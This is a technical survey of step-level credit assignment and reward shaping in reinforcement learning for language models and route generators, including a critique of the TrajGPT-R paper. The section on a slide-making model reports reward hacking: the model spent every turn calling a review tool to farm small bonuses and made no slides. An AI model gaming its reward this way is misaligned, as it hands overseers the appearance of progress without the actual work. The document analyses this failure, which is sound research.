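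Return decomposition learns a reward for each step from the totals of finished sequences. The idea goes back to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2018), in which a recurrent network predicts the final total after every step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyze a simpler version that uses least squares. It chooses the function r that minimizes

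Σ (r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

where the outer sum covers all recorded trajectories, H is the number of steps and R is a trajectory's total reward. Any RL method that needs step rewards can then use r.

Suppose drivers can reach a bridge by Station Road or Mill Lane, and can continue to the hospital by High Street or Park Road. The records contain three of the four possible routes:

| Route | Total reward |
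|---|---|
| Station Road, High Street | 5 |
| Station Road, Park Road | 3 |
| Mill Lane, High Street | 4 |
| Mill Lane, Park Road | Not recorded |

As in inverse reinforcement learning, many step rewards fit these totals, but they all predict the same total for the missing route, 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The prediction works because the reward for Park Road doesn't depend on how the driver reached the bridge.

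### How much the totals can teach

Jia and colleagues prove that this construction works in general. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rewards satisfy, for every policy π,

|J_r(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total, J_r(π) is its expected total under the learned step rewards, N is the number of recorded trajectories, M is the number of candidate reward functions and c is a constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates and that totals lie between 0 and 1.

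C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of

d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

where d is the probability of visiting state s and taking action a there. Learning from recorded step rewards also requires a number of trajectories proportional to C in the worst case. Outcome data is therefore no harder to learn from than step data, apart from factors that are polynomial in the length.

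The proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the recorded trajectories but not in new ones. If the learned reward is 1 too high before the bridge and 1 too low after it, every route still has the correct total. New routes could have wrong totals only if the error differed between Station Road and Mill Lane. But drivers from both roads continue along the same streets, so some recorded totals would then be wrong too, and fitting the reward to the data would correct the error. Errors can remain only in states that are rare in the data, and a new policy visits those states at most C times as often as they appear in the data.

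A polynomial factor can still be large. Jia and colleagues adapted ARMOR, an algorithm for learning from recorded data, to use only the total reward of each trajectory. If these totals are not rescaled to between 0 and 1, their guarantee requires about H³ times as many trajectories as the original. For a 20-step task, that is about 8,000 times as many. These are upper bounds, so the true difference may be much smaller.

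The coverage assumption is a bigger obstacle for text. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, the data come from random choices, and the best policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices do not affect later states, the coverage measure C is only 2. In text, however, the state is everything written so far. The best policy always reaches the correct final state, while random choices reach it once in 2^20 attempts, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models, their measure essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. The theorem is more useful for vehicles and robots, where many histories lead to the same state.

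A similar bound holds for pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with an extra factor of V · e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 1,200 at V = 3. When one response is much better, people choose it almost every time, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

### Reward models for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained one on about 800,000 human labels that marked steps in math solutions as good, bad or neutral. A solution's score was the predicted probability that every step was correct. On 500 test problems with 1,860 candidate solutions each, the process reward model selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

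The two reward models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels. The experiment also tested selection among finished solutions, where the generator could not learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate step rewards by sampling continuations from each step. The reward can be the step's Q-value, which is the average final reward after the step, or its advantage, which is how much the step changes that average, as in VinePPO. Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as step rewards can lead to a suboptimal policy, and that using advantages avoids this problem.

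In their counterexample, a policy first chooses room B or room C, then takes a good or bad action there. In room B, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad one gives 0. In room C, the good action gives 2/3 and the bad one gives 1/2. The policy that supplies the labels always goes to room B and takes the bad action in either room.

| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
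|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room C, good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on the Q-values prefers room C and loses a third of the available reward, because Q-values count the same future reward again at every step before it. Advantages add up, on average, to the true reward minus the labeling policy's expected reward, which is a constant, so they rank policies correctly even when the labels come from a poor policy. Errors in the estimated advantages weaken this guarantee in proportion to the number of steps.

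### Shaping without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping lets a developer write step rewards by hand. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is, and replaces the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without a discount, the added terms sum to the potential Φ at the end of the sequence minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero at the end of every sequence, whether it succeeded or failed, shaping changes the total reward of every sequence for a given prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

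Suppose a trip starts 5 kilometers from the hospital, and the potential Φ is minus a tenth of the remaining distance in kilometers. Driving to 1 kilometer away earns a shaping reward of 0.4. If the trip ends there, resetting the potential to zero adds 0.1, for a total of 0.5. A trip that reaches the hospital also earns 0.5 from shaping, plus the real reward for arriving. If the potential instead kept its last value when a trip ended, the failed trip would earn only 0.4 from shaping, and shaping would have changed the objective.

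Because shaping changes every total reward by the same amount, it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A policy with no chance of success has an expected gradient of zero, with or without shaping. Shaping can only reduce the gradient's noise, much like a good baseline. Methods that emphasize near-term rewards, such as GAE with a low λ, can still get a learning signal from shaping, but their gradient estimates are biased.

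### A bonus that the policy farmed

In *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter language model learned to make slide presentations by calling tools. The reward for each call was the change in the presentation's quality score, plus a small adjustment: 0.01 for a successful call, 0.1 for successfully finishing, and −0.02 for a failed call.

After 200 training steps, average quality had risen from 0.544 to 0.724. After 1,000 steps, the model used all 35 of its turns to call review_deck, a tool that inspects the presentation and always succeeds. It made no slides and collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 in bonuses. The average training reward rose throughout the collapse, from about −0.6 just after step 200 to about −0.1 after step 500.

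The fixed bonus in Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's step reward does not fit the definition of potential-based shaping, although they describe the reward that way. A potential difference is zero when a call leaves the state unchanged, but the model receives this bonus every time it repeats the call.

The bonus is probably only part of the explanation. Under the same formula, a finished presentation of average quality would receive about 1, so endless reviewing did not maximize reward. It was the safest policy, though, because training also deducted 1 point for a failed call and 2 for an unreadable one. Training used groups of two responses, and GRPO's normalization turns any difference between the two rewards, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the small groups and the lack of a KL penalty.

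### Rewarding progress toward a known solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, deliberately reward unfinished work. Their method needs a reference solution for each problem:

1. A language model extracts a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points, from the reference solution and records which points depend on which.
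2. The policy writes its own solution, which the software divides into segments, such as turns or four chunks of equal length.
3. A judge model counts how many points the solution has reached by the end of each segment.
4. Each segment's reward is the increase in this count.

A solution that reaches a later point also gets credit for the earlier points it made unnecessary, and a correct final answer gets credit for every point. Fu and colleagues call this shortcutting, and it lets the policy find a different route to the answer without losing reward.

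Their main theorem is about the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient, which is the size of its mean divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a task has n points, and the policy reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the points on which that point depends.

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | Proportional to p^(n/2) |
| Share of points reached, applied to the whole sequence | Proportional to 1/√n, under regularity conditions |
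| Points reached in each segment, when every point depends on the last | Constant |
| Points reached in each segment, when the points are independent | Proportional to √n |

The number of samples needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. With p = 0.5, going from 8 to 24 points multiplies the number of samples needed by 65,536 for the outcome reward and by 3 for the whole-sequence count, but leaves it unchanged for segment rewards.

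Although the ratio is constant for a chain of points, the policy learns the early points first. Few attempts reach the later points, so the early ones supply nearly all of the signal, and learning moves along the chain as the policy improves. The theorem's segment-level estimate credits each segment only for its own points, not for helping with later ones. This lowers the noise but makes the estimate differ from the exact gradient whenever points depend on one another.

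In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on synthetic math problems that required 8, 16 or 24 operations. These are the success rates, in percent, after 400 million training tokens:

| Method | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Judge of each segment's correctness | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
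| Points reached, whole sequence | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Segment rewards had no advantage on the short problems but a large one on the longer problems. The poor results in the third row suggest that making rewards denser is not enough by itself, since a segment can be correct without bringing the solution any closer to an answer.

The gains also depended on the outcome reward and on how advantages were scaled. On the 24-operation problems, success fell to 6.3% when Fu and colleagues removed the outcome reward they had added to the segment rewards. It fell to 7.1% when they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does.

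Fu and colleagues also ran a harder test on 382 math problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. They trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens per solution and tested with a limit of 16,384. Training on the outcome reward left the success rate at 0.4%, while progressive point matching raised it to 3.5%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. With point matching, about 95% of the sampled solutions contributed to training, compared with 0.2% under the outcome reward. The success rate is still low, and the test problems appear to be the training problems, so the result is weak evidence of performance on new ones.

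On a set of problems the model could already solve fairly often, the results were mixed. Compared with the outcome reward, success rose from 35.4% to 37.9% on one competition and fell from 56.0% to 53.5% on another.

Unlike potential-based shaping, progressive point matching changes the objective, because failed solutions keep the credit for their progress. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if some policy can solve the problem every time, but this guarantee does not extend to imperfect policies. For example, a policy that always reaches 90% of the points but never the answer scores higher than one that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches nothing. The training limit of 4,096 tokens can create this situation, since a policy that cannot finish within it can earn reward only for partial progress.

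The judge is another learned model that the policy could exploit. Fu and colleagues tested the judge by giving the policy increasingly long parts of the reference solution. If the judge is accurate, its count should rise with the success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with a specially written prompt and 0.768 with a standard grading prompt.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

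Jia and colleagues study a fixed collection of trajectories that they assume covers good behavior, while Fu and colleagues ask whether a policy that has to produce its own data will ever sample a success.

The two analyses agree where they overlap. In a chain of n points, a sample from the policy contains a full solution with probability p^n. A policy that always succeeds therefore has a coverage ratio of at least 1/p^n relative to those samples, and the number of trajectories required by Jia and colleagues' bound grows at this rate. Fu and colleagues' theorem gives the same growth for the outcome reward.

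Adding step labels to a fixed set of failed attempts would not remove the problem, because labels on the early steps don't show how to complete the later ones. Segment rewards help because the policy keeps training on new samples. Once it has learned to reach the early points, those samples include attempts at the later ones. Jia and colleagues leave this online setting to future work.

The two papers also use "outcome" differently. Jia and colleagues' outcome reward is a sum of step rewards, like a score of 7 out of 10 on an exam, while Fu and colleagues' is pass or fail. If passing requires all 10 answers to be correct, the result can be written as a sum over questions only if each state also records whether all the earlier answers were right. Few samples then reach the states where they were all right, so coverage is poor again.

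Fu and colleagues' method uses a worked solution to every problem, which the outcome reward does not. Their experiments therefore show the combined benefit of having these solutions and rewarding progress. A developer without reference solutions cannot expect the same gains from dividing a terminal score among intermediate steps.

### Step credit for agents

Agents that act through tools often succeed by roundabout paths. A terminal reward reinforces the detours along with the useful steps. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, identify detours by replaying successful attempts with steps removed:

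1. Remove one step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it.
2. Run the shortened attempt in the environment.
3. If it still succeeds, label the removed steps redundant. Otherwise, label the step necessary.
4. Continue with the next step, leaving out everything already found redundant.

A small language model learns to predict these labels. During RL, necessary steps get a higher advantage, and successful attempts lose reward in proportion to their share of redundant steps. Wen and colleagues also add edited attempts to the training data. They delete redundant steps from successful attempts, correct badly formatted actions, and restart failed attempts just before the first mistake.

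They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. GiGPO, an earlier method with step-level credit, compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
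| GRPO | 78.1 | 58.3 | 87.5 | 65.9 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.2 | 88.3 | 68.8 |
| TrajEvolve | 92.2 | 71.9 | 95.3 | 82.0 |

Removing the edited attempts from TrajEvolve lowered performance more than removing the step-level advantages did, so step credit was not the main cause of its lead. The edits address exploration as well as credit assignment, because they give the policy successes that it would rarely sample by itself.

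The replay method can label steps only in successful attempts, and Wen and colleagues first needed about 2,000 successes from a 14-billion-parameter model to train the label predictor. The method also cannot determine whether actions that only gather information were necessary, because removing them from a replay changes nothing, so Wen and colleagues label them all necessary. In the slide-making task, this rule would have marked review_deck calls in successful attempts as necessary and could have encouraged more of them.

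### Why one token can be enough in distillation

If dense feedback were valuable in itself, discarding nearly all of it should do serious harm. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, found otherwise in on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes a solution and a teacher model scores every token by

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

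Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Liu and colleagues kept the score for one token in each solution and ignored the rest. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three math competitions:

| Training | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 8B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| All tokens | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| One random token | 15.6 | 29.9 |
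| Token with the highest score | 29.0 | 48.1 |
| Token with the lowest score | 26.8 | 42.8 |

Training on one random token improved the student in all nine teacher–student pairs tested. The best sparse variant, which used at most about 0.2% of the tokens, matched training on all tokens in two pairs and beat it in seven. The method saves memory but little time, because the student still has to generate complete solutions.

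This result does not transfer directly to a learned reward for finished sequences. The teacher's score for a token comes directly from two known probabilities and does not depend on how the solution ends. With a terminal reward, the training method must infer each token's contribution. GRPO and REINFORCE give every token in a sequence the same advantage, so they don't identify the token that mattered, and a random choice would usually miss it, as in the 100-token example. Liu and colleagues found that neither algorithm improved the model when training used so few tokens.

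PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token. Training on only one token per response improved the model, but its accuracy per attempt was lower than ordinary PPO's when ordinary PPO was working properly. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in PPO's estimated advantages explain the gap. These experiments used a verifier, whereas a learned reward model would add its own errors, and selecting the tokens with the most extreme advantages would tend to select those with the largest errors.

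### Finding out which difficulty a task has

Before adding step rewards, a developer can check whether the problem is a lack of successes or poor credit assignment. The first step is to measure the success rate on about 64 samples for each of 100 or more prompts, at the length limit planned for training. If none of a prompt's 64 samples succeeds, its true success rate is probably below 4.6%. A learned reward model gives even useless responses a score, so people or a trusted verifier need to decide which samples count as successes.

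The success rate q determines how often a group of k responses contains both successes and failures, which group baselines need in order to learn from a pass-or-fail reward:

1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

For groups of eight, this is 83% at a success rate of 20%, but only 3% at a success rate of 0.4%.

If successes are common enough, the second measurement is how well their gradients agree:

1. For each success on a prompt, compute the gradient of the response's log-probability. A small part of the network, such as one layer, is enough for a rough estimate.
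2. Divide the successes into two random halves and average the gradients in each half.
3. Take the dot product of the two averages. This estimates the squared size of the signal.
4. Subtract it from the average squared length of the individual gradients. The remainder is the squared size of the noise.
5. Average both quantities over many prompts and divide the noise by the signal.

The resulting ratio is roughly the number of successes at which noise and signal are equal. If it is much larger than the number of successes in each update, credit assignment is a problem. Repeating the calculation on all responses, with each token's gradient weighted by its advantage, shows how a proposed form of step credit compares with equal advantages. If the ratio barely falls with step credit, step credit is probably not worth adding.

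| Success rate | Noise ratio | Main difficulty | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Too few successes to measure | Exploration | Better pretraining, easier prompts, or rewards for progress toward a reference solution |
| Moderate | Far above the successes per update | Credit assignment | Larger groups, estimated step advantages, or potential-based shaping |
| Moderate | Below the successes per update | Neither | Keep the terminal reward |

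## A worked case: generating urban vehicle routes

TrajGPT-R generates a vehicle's route through a city from its origin, destination and departure time. Privacy rules limit access to recorded trips, and Wang and colleagues built the system to produce synthetic ones for traffic management and urban planning. They pretrained a generator on recorded routes, fitted a reward model to the same kind of data, and used the reward model to fine-tune the generator.

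### Turning a trip into tokens

A route is a sequence of links, which are stretches of road between junctions. The Tokyo network in one of the experiments has 290,016 links, but the generator never chooses among all of them. At each step it picks one of at most nine links that lead out of the current one. Three tokens describe each step:

- The state token combines the current link, the origin, the destination, the departure time and the speed at the start of the trip.
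- The action token is the number of the chosen outgoing link.
- The return-to-go token is 1 while the vehicle is traveling and 0 once it has arrived.

This token is the same for every unfinished trip, so unlike the return-to-go in Decision Transformer, it carries no information about the trip's quality. Pretraining uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the recorded actions. The networks are small, with two or three attention layers.

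*MobilityGPT* (Haydari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the next link from all the links in the network, then filters the output with a table of connected links. The table raised the share of moves that joined connected links from 83–87% to 100%. Numbering the outgoing links, as TrajGPT-R does, avoids most impossible jumps from the start, but "link 2" points in a different direction at each junction, so the generator has to learn the numbering separately at each junction.

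### A reward for every turn

The reward model comes from inverse soft-Q learning. For each possible action it adds two numbers:

Q(s, a) = general part + individual part

The general part depends on the origin, destination, current link and departure time. The individual part depends on the origin, destination, departure time and driver, and should capture personal tastes. Wang and colleagues give the example of older people who prefer a smoother but longer route.

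The individual part can do little of this under the published formula, which adds four learned vectors, one for each input, and applies a single linear layer. The current link is not among the inputs. A driver's identity therefore contributes the same nine numbers, one per action, at every junction of every trip. These numbers could favor the second outgoing link everywhere, but they cannot represent a preference for smooth roads or for a particular bridge. No experiment measures the effect of removing the individual part.

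The reward model scores every choice in a route, although Wang and colleagues call the reward "trajectory-wise", which suggests one score for the finished route. A value network converts these scores into an advantage for each step through GAE. Because each turn gets immediate feedback, the reward is dense, and fine-tuning never has to divide one late score among many turns.

The paper's appendix describes Q itself as the reward signal. If the software uses Q without subtracting the discounted value of the next link, it counts the same future reward again at every step. Jia and colleagues showed that this mistake can give a worse policy a higher score.

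The discount factor also limits how much credit a step receives for later consequences. At 0.9 per step, a consequence 50 links later has a weight of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The reward can still help on long routes, because the reward model has access to the destination and can score each turn on whether it leads there. But this score is local, so it does little to test long-term credit assignment.

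MobilityGPT was fine-tuned with an explicit reward model in 2024, although Wang and colleagues present TrajGPT-R as the first urban route generator trained this way. Given the start of a recorded trip, MobilityGPT generated two completions, and Haydari and colleagues labeled the one closer to the recorded length as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs to score whole routes, then fine-tuned the generator with PPO. On taxi trips in Porto, the divergence between generated and real trip lengths was 0.124 with PPO, 0.163 with DPO and 0.171 with supervised fine-tuning. The match to real origins and destinations hardly differed (0.114 to 0.116), so the benefit appeared mainly in trip length, which had defined the preferences.

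### The objective that the experiments used

The paper first gives the standard KL-penalized objective, with the advantage in place of the reward. Wang and colleagues found another objective more stable and used it instead:

α · E[A_t] − L

Here L is the pretraining loss on recorded routes, and α is 0.02. The paper reports no results for the KL-penalized version. A KL penalty can work with similar generators. In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) varied the penalty's weight a hundredfold, and their realism score stayed between 0.7724 and 0.7740.

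An α of 0.02 gives the reward little influence unless the advantages are large. Suppose 70% of recorded drivers turn left at a junction and 30% turn right, and the advantages are +1 for left and −1 for right. The policy that maximizes the combined objective turns left 70.8% of the time, or 77% if the advantages are ten times larger. The paper does not report the size of the advantages, so the reward's actual influence is unknown.

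The supervised loss plausibly explains why variety did not fall. On average, it equals a constant plus the forward KL divergence from the recorded choices to the policy. This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for a choice that drivers make approaches zero. If the policy at this junction turned left 99.99% of the time, the supervised loss would rise by 2.15 nats, while the reward term would improve by only 0.012. The reverse KL divergence in the standard objective penalizes lost choices less. Even if the policy never turned right, its divergence from a reference model that matched the drivers would be only 0.36 nats.

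This explanation remains untested, because the paper reports only one value of α. A supervised term also does not guarantee that quality keeps improving. *Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) kept a similar term while tuning a driving model against a learned reward. The model was a diffusion model, which produces a whole plan by gradually removing noise. Its driving score rose from 0.8512 before tuning to 0.8753 after 1,000 steps, then fell to 0.8123 after 2,000, a typical case of reward overoptimization. Only final results are available for TrajGPT-R, so nobody can tell whether it was near such a peak.

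### Results on three datasets

The experiments used three collections of trips:

- **Toyota:** 295,488 trips by Toyota vehicles in the Tokyo area in late 2021.
- **T-Drive:** 367,852 trips by Beijing taxis during one week in 2008.
- **Porto:** more than 700,000 taxi trips over a year from July 2013.

Only the Toyota routes consist of road links. For the other two sets of routes, Wang and colleagues divided the city into square cells, and the nine actions are moves on this grid. The Porto description probably contains an error. It gives cells that appear to be 200 meters wide and one decision every ten minutes, so a taxi limited to neighboring cells could not exceed 1.7 kilometers per hour.

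For each dataset, they generated 5,000 routes with the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned with DPO, and the version fine-tuned with the reward model.

| Dataset | Version | Jaccard similarity | Link divergence | Link entropy | Pair entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Pretrained | 0.390 | 0.028 | 14.07 | 14.41 |
| Toyota | DPO | 0.499 | 0.021 | 14.44 | 14.75 |
| Toyota | Reward model | 0.524 | 0.016 | 14.85 | 14.82 |
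| T-Drive | Pretrained | 0.617 | 0.005 | 8.06 | 9.87 |
| T-Drive | DPO | 0.612 | 0.005 | 8.49 | 10.12 |
| T-Drive | Reward model | 0.635 | 0.005 | 8.57 | 10.22 |
| Porto | Pretrained | 0.319 | 0.023 | 8.13 | 9.17 |
| Porto | DPO | 0.337 | 0.024 | 8.06 | 9.06 |
| Porto | Reward model | 0.522 | 0.013 | 10.13 | 10.75 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of links that a generated and a recorded route share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two ten-link routes with seven links in common score 7/13, or 0.54. Link divergence compares how often the generated routes as a whole use each link with how often the recorded routes do. It is 0 when the two sets' link use is identical and 0.69 when they have no links in common.

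Link entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the generated routes spread over the network. A value of b bits corresponds to 2^b equally used links, so the Toyota figures correspond to a rise from about 17,000 equally used links to 30,000. Pair entropy is the same measure for pairs of consecutive links. For T-Drive and Porto, grid cells replace links.

The reward-model version has the highest Jaccard similarity and entropy on all three datasets, but its lead varies greatly. DPO alone achieves about four-fifths of the improvement in Jaccard similarity on Toyota, but less than a tenth on Porto. On T-Drive, neither method changes much.

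### Whether the reward caused the gains

The most important missing comparison is with a model given the same number of extra steps of supervised training alone. The fine-tuning objective contains the full pretraining loss, so the reward-model version received more supervised training than the pretrained model. If pretraining had stopped early, the extra training alone could have improved the results. Setting α to zero would test this.

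As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also generated routes with inverse soft-Q learning alone, the method behind their reward model. On Toyota, these routes had a Jaccard similarity of 0.236, below the pretrained generator's 0.390. Of the other datasets, only Porto had a similar or smaller gap in relative terms. The baseline may differ from the reward model in some details, but if the reward model has similar weaknesses, following it closely would make the routes less accurate, and a small α would be a sensible precaution.

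The comparison with DPO does not isolate credit assignment either. The two versions differ in whether they use an explicit reward model, whether training samples new actions, and whether the objective keeps the supervised loss. The paper also does not explain how the preference pairs for DPO were built. A direct test would give the same total reward at the end of each route instead of at every turn, and keep everything else fixed.

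The evidence on long routes is a set of maps of selected routes with more than 50 links. On these maps, the routes from the reward-model version look closest to the recorded ones. No table gives accuracy by route length, although it could be calculated from the existing 5,000 routes. Wang and colleagues say that errors accumulating on extremely long routes are an unsolved problem.

The paper reports neither error bars nor repeated training runs. Variation between training runs is probably a bigger concern than chance in the choice of routes. Jaccard similarity lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 5,000 routes is at most 0.007, while the lead over DPO on Toyota is 0.025. Retraining with a different random seed could still change the results by that much. The large improvement on Porto is less likely to be due to random variation in training, but it could come from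 the extra supervised steps.

### Entropy across a city and variety for one trip

A generator can have higher link entropy than another and still offer fewer routes between the same two places. Suppose each of 1,000 trips has its own road, and a generator always takes it. Its link entropy is about 10 bits, even though it never varies the route for any trip. A second generator that chooses at random between the same two central roads for every trip has a link entropy of only 1 bit.

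Subtracting link entropy from pair entropy in the published figures gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty about the next link when only the current link is known. Between the pretrained and reward-model versions, this estimate fell from 0.34 bits to about zero on Toyota, from 1.81 to 1.65 on T-Drive, and from 1.04 to 0.62 on Porto. So although the generated routes covered more of each city, they became more predictable from one link to the next. Part of the fall may be an artifact, because spreading 5,000 routes over more links leaves fewer visits to each link and so fewer chances to observe different choices.

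The wider coverage probably matches real traffic better on Toyota and Porto, where link divergence fell by more than 40%. On T-Drive, divergence stayed at 0.005. The paper does not give the entropy of the recorded routes, so readers cannot tell whether the higher entropy values came closer to the real ones or exceeded them. Variety could be tested by generating many routes for each of several hundred common trips and comparing their spread with that of the recorded routes for the same trips.

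### A traffic simulator with some of the missing comparisons

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, fine-tuned R1Sim, which simulates the movements of all road users in a scene for eight seconds. Like TrajGPT-R, it generates one token at a time, but each token is a short movement. A hand-written formula calculates the reward at each step. The reward starts at +1, or −1 for a collision, and shrinks toward zero the farther the vehicle is from its recorded position. The main measure is a realism score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the simulated movements make the recorded ones more probable.

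These are the scores on the test scenes:

| Training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.7591 |
| Pretraining and RL | 0.7675 |
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | 0.7687 |
| Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL | 0.7688 |

The supervised fine-tuning used sequences that the model had generated itself while staying close to the recorded paths. It improved realism slightly more than RL did, and adding RL afterwards gave almost no further improvement. Comparing RL only with the pretrained model would have made the reward look much more useful.

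Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared a reward at every step with a reward only at the end. On the validation scenes, the model trained with the step reward scored 0.7683 and the one trained with the final reward scored 0.7635. The model before RL, with the same sampling method, scored 0.7670, so training with the final reward made the simulator worse. This comparison is closer to a test of credit assignment than anything in the TrajGPT-R paper, but it is imperfect because the final reward depends only on the last step and so contains less information about the path.

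The scores in R1Sim's main ablations are averages of five runs, with a printed spread of up to ±0.03. If the spread is on the same scale as the scores, it is larger than every gap above, but it may be in percentage points. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports uncertainty more clearly. It uses a version of the realism score as the reward and raises the realism score from 0.7804 to 0.7830, with standard errors of about 0.0003 and paired tests across scenes. These standard errors cover differences between scenes, but not between training runs.

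Fine-tuning reduced R1Sim's token entropy, a measure of uncertainty at a single decision, in both easy and difficult scenes, while realism rose. Lower uncertainty at each step can therefore accompany a better match to recorded traffic. The Toyota and Porto results may show the same pattern.

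## Why optimizing a reward narrows the outputs

A policy can lose variety even when training works perfectly, because the distribution that maximizes the objective, called the target distribution, may be narrow. The target distribution depends on the reward, the reference model and the penalty weight β, and its formula shows how much variety perfect training would leave. Real training can also miss the target and produce an even narrower distribution.

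### The distribution that the objective defines as best

For one prompt, the KL-penalized objective is an average over the policy's own samples:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The target distribution is the one that appeared in the derivation of DPO:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three steps show that this distribution maximizes the objective:

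1. Write the reward as in the DPO derivation: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Substitute this into J. The two log π_ref terms cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β · E[log(π(y)/π*(y))].
3. The remaining average is a KL divergence, so J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise. Maximizing the objective is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target π*. The KL divergence in the penalty instead compares the policy with the reference model.

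*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the target π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. This interpretation separates two kinds of failure, choosing a bad target and approximating a good target badly during training.

Suppose a reference model generates three routes to a hospital, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 0. The target changes with β as follows:

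| | Bridge Street (reward 1.0) | Mill Lane (reward 1.2) | Station Road (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Target, β = 1 | 59.8% | 36.5% | 3.7% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 21.3% | 78.7% | Below 0.001% |
| Target, β = 0.01 | Below 0.001% | Nearly 100% | Below 0.001% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward. Moving probability from any other sequence to the best one raises this average, so if one sequence is best, it ends up with all the probability. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may need only the best one, but point out that a model's most likely output is often poor and that the spread of its outputs indicates the model's uncertainty.

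They also say that fine-tuned models keep the fluency and diversity of the original because of the KL penalty. The table shows that this is true only if β is large enough relative to the rewards.

### How small differences in reward become large differences in probability

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the target by comparing two sequences at a time. Z cancels in the comparison, which leaves

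log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model gives both sequences the same probability, only the rewards matter. These are the results for a reward gap of 0.1:

| β | How many times as likely the better sequence becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.005 | 490 million |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. The effect of β depends on its size relative to the spread of rewards, so a developer who multiplies all rewards by ten must also multiply β by ten to keep the same target.

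If the two sequences have equal rewards, the last term of the formula is zero. A 9:1 probability ratio between them in the reference model then stays 9:1 in the target, whatever the value of β. This applies to any two correct answers under a verifier, since both score 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues also count this second case as a cause of collapse. That description fits when the reference model is already lopsided. With a ratio of 999:1, the target contains almost none of the rarer answer, and the objective does not push training to produce it more often. But the objective preserves whatever variety the reference model had among the correct answers.

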